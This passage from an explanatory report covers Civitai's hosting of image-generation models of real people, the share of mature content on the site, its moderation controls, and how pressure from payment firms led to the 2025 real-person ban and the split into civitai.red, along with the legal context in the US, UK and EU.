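The often-quoted figure that 96% of these models depict women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, after removing those with few downloads. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 depicted real people, and that 2,008 of these depicted women. For the full set of 34,439, they checked only the hundred most downloaded, of which 97 depicted women.

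Many of the people were not very famous. More than a thousand of the models had tags for Instagram, and one reproduced someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the people from model names and tags, and kept only names on which at least two agreed, which left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, and adult performers came second among women. Since a language model can recognise only people with some public record, the list probably leaves out private individuals.

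Tips cannot explain much of this activity. The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had together received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500, which is about 4 cents per model. In the draft by Wei and colleagues, models with the real-person marker were also less popular than the rest, averaging 582 downloads compared with 1,539. That puts their share of all downloads between 6% and 7%.

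These findings don't show how often people used the models to make sexual pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 14.5% of the models but "nude" on only 0.2%. Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had good reason not to advertise that use. Outsiders also can't see what people make with a model once they have downloaded it.

### How much of Civitai is mature

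Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, has long said that mature material is a minority of the site. In late 2023, the company told the journalist Goldman, for *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, that less than 20% of what people had posted was rated PG-13 or above. It rejected an earlier figure of 60% because that came from only 50,000 images, made while the generator was still in internal testing. A user quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* put the share at 90%.

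The answer depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Period | Mature share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | up to December 2023 | 17% | Sexual tags; Wei and colleagues |
| Models | up to December 2023 | about 9% | Civitai's own marker; calculated from the draft by Wei and colleagues |
| Model downloads | up to December 2023 | about 24% | Same marker and draft |
| Posted images | up to December 2023 | 72% | Tags, including "sexy attire"; Wei and colleagues |
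| Posted images | January 2023 | 41% | Civitai's ratings; Wagner and Cetinic |
| Posted images | December 2024 | 80% | Civitai's ratings; Wagner and Cetinic |
| Bounties | October 2023 to January 2025 | 43% | Example image rated R or higher; Ghosh and colleagues |

Maier's figure is consistent with the data on models but not with the data on images. Wagner and Cetinic cite an earlier study by Palmini and colleagues, which found that 56% of images were mature in October 2023, shortly before the interview. A stricter definition of mature content cannot explain the difference, because the company's figure already included PG-13, which covers revealing clothes and light gore.

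The share of mature content differs so much between models and images partly because people can make sexual pictures with ordinary models. Wei and colleagues traced 37% of the mature images to models that were not mature. Mature models were also used more, averaging 36 posted images each, compared with 24 for other models.

The images are harder to compare with the bounties. Wagner and Cetinic seem to count everything above PG as mature, since they do so elsewhere in the paper, which would make their shares higher than a count starting at R. The shares also depend on the rating system. Civitai's ratings were stricter than OpenAI's moderation program, which flagged 31% of the bounties with pictures for sexual content, violence or self-harm when Ghosh and colleagues ran it.

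People also post only a small part of what they generate. The company told Goldman that users were making 3 million images a day, more than the 2.7 million that Wei and colleagues found on the whole site that December. Nobody outside Civitai knows how many of the unposted images were mature.

Maier also argued that people who make sexual images improve the models for everyone. He told Goldman that if a model learns some parts of the body badly, it may also get others wrong, such as fingers. This is plausible because the same weights are used to generate the whole body, but none of the four studies tested it.

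All four samples predate the May 2025 ban on real-person models, and later counts are not directly comparable. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched search terms associated with abuse, but the terms included common words such as "realistic" and "girl", so a match is weak evidence of a model's purpose. Wang and colleagues' 2026 sample of forbidden or restricted models includes 10,678 from Civitai, but only 935 models in the whole sample were for real people. The ban could explain why this is far below the earlier totals, but so could the search method, which used a fixed list of 99 keywords and could easily have missed models labelled only with a person's name.

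## Who can restrict what Civitai distributes

A moderator can judge an image by looking at it, but a model file is harder to judge. Gorwa and Veale (2024) give two reasons in *Moderating model marketplaces*. A model can contain content, because the right prompt may reproduce some of its training material. It is also a tool that other people will use in ways its maker may never have considered.

Sometimes a model has memorised a picture and can reproduce it almost exactly. Gorwa and Veale argue that hosting such a model is much like hosting the picture in a compressed file. More often, a model produces something that was not in its training data in that form, such as a new drawing in an artist's exact style, and the law on this is much less clear. The printmaker could upload either kind of linocut adapter. One trained for too long may reproduce one of the thirty prints nearly unchanged, while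 a well-trained one reproduces only the style. The two files look alike, and the host may not learn which it has until people are already using it.

A host judging a model as a tool could ask what its maker intends, which is usually clear from the title and description. It could act only on evidence that people have misused the model. Or it could consider what people are likely to do with the model, whatever the maker intended. Gorwa and Veale compare these tests to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Reading a description takes little effort, but finding or predicting misuse requires staff who can follow what happens outside the site.

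An adapter that reproduces an actor's face might be offered for fan portraits, which is a harmless stated purpose. It fails the test of actual misuse once someone shows that it has produced a sexual picture of the actor. It arguably fails the test of likely use as soon as it is published, since anyone can combine it with a checkpoint that generates nudity. Until 2025, Civitai mostly judged models by their stated purpose, accepting models of real people but banning sexual pictures of them.

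Hugging Face had to make a similar choice in 2022, when it had no content policy for such a case. A YouTuber had uploaded a language model trained on posts from 4chan's far-right message board. The company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online but add more warnings and remove the button for trying it in a browser. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

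### Civitai's own controls

Most of Civitai's moderation deals with prompts and images. At the start of 2025 it checked prompts against word patterns covering 18,000 concepts and used a moderation service from OpenAI, according to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). In March it added a model that examines the generated images. Staff write the rules in software from the company Moonbounce and can test a change on hundreds of images before applying it. Other programs look for the likenesses of real people. Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, helps Civitai detect abuse material in uploaded and generated images.

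Users also help by rating how mature images are in Knights of New Order, a game Civitai launched in May 2025. It was soon collecting millions of ratings a month. Under the rules in Releasebot's copy of the November 2026 changelog, a player at the basic rate needs 4,000 correct votes to earn 1,000 Buzz, which is worth about a dollar.

*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), published by Thorn, gives the most detailed figures on these controls. Civitai committed to Thorn's child-safety principles in April 2024, and by January 2025 it had detected 252,511 prompts that broke the rules. This was 0.027% of all requests, which implies that the generator received about 935 million requests in nine months. Civitai found 178 generated images of child sexual abuse and reported all of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such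 reports. It may have missed others, because its programs for recognising minors and sexual content were only 75% to 80% accurate. Civitai supplied the figures, and Thorn did not audit them.

Models get less scrutiny than pictures. Users had filed 11,048 reports about models by January 2025. Someone who reports a model has to show that it made the offending picture. If Civitai removes the model, it adds the file's hash, a digital fingerprint, to a list that blocks future uploads of the same file. Portnoff saw no gaps in how Civitai guarded its generator against abusive content, but saw only "some progress" on hosting other people's models responsibly, a commitment Civitai made when it joined. Civitai had not started on another commitment, encouraging model makers to take responsibility for child safety.

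None of these controls reaches a file that someone has already downloaded, and the ban on copied files applies only to Civitai.

### OctoML and the payment firms

Social media companies have mostly changed their moderation under pressure from copyright holders, advertisers and governments. Gorwa and Veale expected model hosts to face similar pressure. Some of the earliest pressure on Civitai came from OctoML, which provided the computing for its on-site generator. In December 2023, 404 Media reported on leaked chats about images that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML first added a filter against sexually explicit images, then ended its business with Civitai. In the same period, Civitai blocked nude images of some celebrities and began altering requests for mature images to keep children out of them.

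OctoML could refuse to generate images, but it had no control over Civitai's library of models. Its exit also did not stop image generation for long. Portnoff's figures imply that Civitai handled over 3 million requests a day in the following year.

Payment firms were harder to replace. Civitai later wrote that in January 2025 they told it to remove all mature content or lose the ability to take payments. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money with content showing real people and made such content harder to find. Its new moderation software let it apply the payment firms' new categories within hours.

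These concessions were not enough, and on 19 May Civitai announced that it would stop accepting card payments on 23 May. From that date, users could not buy Buzz or start new memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

Civitai banned all models and images of real people on 22 May, the day before the cutoff. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as a condition it had to meet that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, safe-for-work images as well as mature ones, and fan art of characters that resembled the actors who played them, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. It applied regardless of a model's stated purpose, which Civitai had previously relied on.

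The ban did not bring card payments back. Civitai tried gift cards and cryptocurrency, but the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The loss of card payments is the obvious explanation, though some customers may also have left because of the ban itself or because Civitai blocked the UK that summer.

### From Civitai Green to civitai.red

Civitai responded by separating its worksafe business from the rest. It had opened Civitai Green in August 2025 as a filtered view of the main site. In October it gave Green its own currency, which customers could buy by card through the payment company Stripe. Civitai.com kept its mature content but did not accept card payments.

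The new payment rules limited the use of Blue Buzz for mature pictures but not for training LoRAs. Civitai explained that Blue Buzz was "still good for making the tools, just not certain types of images". This difference had narrowed by October 2026, when, according to Releasebot's copy of the changelog, Civitai was warning training customers without a membership that using mature pictures would require Yellow Buzz.

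In October 2025, Civitai promised that civitai.com would remain its "freedom-first platform". Six months later, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site and mature content moved to civitai.red. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* attributes the split largely to pressure from payment firms. According to *Civitai alternative*, a marketing page from its competitor Sogni, customers of the mature site can pay only in cryptocurrency.

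Civitai.com and civitai.red have separate terms of service but share the same models, files, downloads and reviews. Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content as the creator types it. A model with a tame cover on civitai.com can still be the same file that civitai.red advertises with explicit pictures. The split affects what visitors see and how they pay much more than what the models can do.

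Mature content remained subject to at least one earlier restriction after it left the worksafe site. Civitai.red relaxed some of its rules in September 2026 but still prohibited incest, one of the subjects Civitai had banned under payment pressure in April 2025.

### Payment firms as regulators

Civitai complains that the payment firms wanted mature content removed rather than better moderated, so no improvement in its filters could have satisfied them. It also says that even payment companies that specialise in risky businesses are nervous about open model sharing, however good a site's safeguards are. In response, it proposes "deCivitai", software that would let many communities run their own versions of the site under their own rules, so that no payment firm or government could shut them all down.

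The bans also removed harmless content. The real-person rule applies even to a safe-for-work model that someone has trained on their own face. Civitai said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might eventually allow such models back.

Civitai's own rules had not worked. It prohibited sexual pictures of real people while hosting tens of thousands of models of real people, and its ban on bounties for real people did not stop the requests. When payment firms put its card payments at risk, it banned all models of real people within days, which it could have done all along.

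That is a good argument for the pressure over real people, who can be humiliated by pictures they never agreed to. It is a much weaker argument for the January ultimatum, which also covered drawings of invented adults. The firms used the same threat for both, and people outside the negotiations had no say in what the firms prohibited. Civitai never fully gave in to the ultimatum. It gave up real-person models and half its paying customers, and moved its mature content to another web address.

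### Where removed models went

Other sites could still host what Civitai removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. These uploads appear to breach the site's content policy, which since 2023 has restricted sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and any content published without that consent.

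Tensor.Art, a site much like Civitai, was a less dependable alternative. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July 2025 the site announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment firms. Hugging Face may be less exposed to this pressure, since it has large technology companies as investors and sells computing and other services to people who build AI systems.

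The 5,000 re-uploaded models amount to about one-seventh of the real-person models that researchers counted on Civitai around the end of 2024. The true share is probably lower, because people kept adding models until the ban. So most of the collection did not reappear in that one place, though copies may exist on other sites and on private computers. TechTactician describes a catalogue of models deleted from Civitai that links to copies elsewhere but stores no model files. The catalogue identifies models by their hashes, the same kind of fingerprint Civitai uses to block them.

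Removing a model still makes it harder to find and use for people who have not yet downloaded it. On Civitai, they could find it through search, look at sample pictures and reviews, and run it without owning a graphics card. A copy re-uploaded to Hugging Face lacks most of these features. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the site a "critical resource" for making nonconsensual pictures. The ban probably made abuse harder for casual users and did little to stop anyone who already had the files. Nobody has measured how many such pictures people made before and after the ban, so its effect on the amount of abuse is unknown.

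Closed models are much easier to withdraw. When OpenAI shut down its connection for Sora 2, nobody could keep using the model through Civitai or move it to another host. In the same week of October 2026, Civitai retired Google's Imagen 4 because the model had not completed a generation since August. Civitai also planned to redirect remaining requests for OpenAI's first GPT Image model to version 1.5 before OpenAI shut down the older model.

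The makers of open models cannot disable a model once people have downloaded it. When Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, others uploaded it again. Stability AI's ban on explicit uses led Civitai to take some models off its generator, but Stability AI could not disable the copies people already had. This also benefits an illustrator whose workflow depends on an old checkpoint, since no company can take the checkpoint away by ending a service.

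### What the law covers

Civitai cited new legislation as a second reason for the real-person ban, first mentioning the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones realistic enough to pass as genuine. Since May 2026, sites that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

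The Act covers "visual depictions". A sexual picture in a model's gallery can fall under it, but on a plain reading the adapter that made the picture does not, because it is a file of numbers. The Act also doesn't require anyone to remove a safe-for-work portrait. Civitai's ban therefore went well beyond the Act, which suggests that the payment talks influenced the ban's scope more than the new law did.

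UK law reaches further in some cases. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers computer-generated "pseudo-photographs" of children and data "capable of conversion" into one. Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could meet that definition under some conditions. A bill the government introduced in February 2025 proposed a specific offence for AI models made to produce child sexual abuse images.

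The law is less certain for adults. In England and Wales, the offence of sharing intimate images covers a picture that only "appears" to show the victim, so an AI-generated one can count. Gorwa and Veale ask when a model should count as equivalent to the pictures it can make. It might count when someone publishes it with a prompt that produces them, or simply because it could produce them. The answer matters for adapters because almost any model of a real person can produce such pictures once a user combines it with a suitable checkpoint.

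The European Union's main laws were not written for model hosts. The strictest duties in its Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Civitai's last known audience was about 10 million a month worldwide. Civitai cited the EU's AI Act as another reason for its ban, but Gorwa and Veale found that the Act treats model hosts as neither developers nor users of AI. Hosts might count as distributors, but that would conflict with the protection they have for what their users upload. Regulators can still use the EU's general product safety rules to order a host to take something down.

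The UK's Online Safety Act has had the most visible effect on Civitai. Since July 2025, it has required online services that allow pornography to check visitors' ages rigorously. Civitai responded that month by blocking visitors from the UK, including those who wanted only non-explicit models, such as linocut styles. Models that UK users had already downloaded continued to work.
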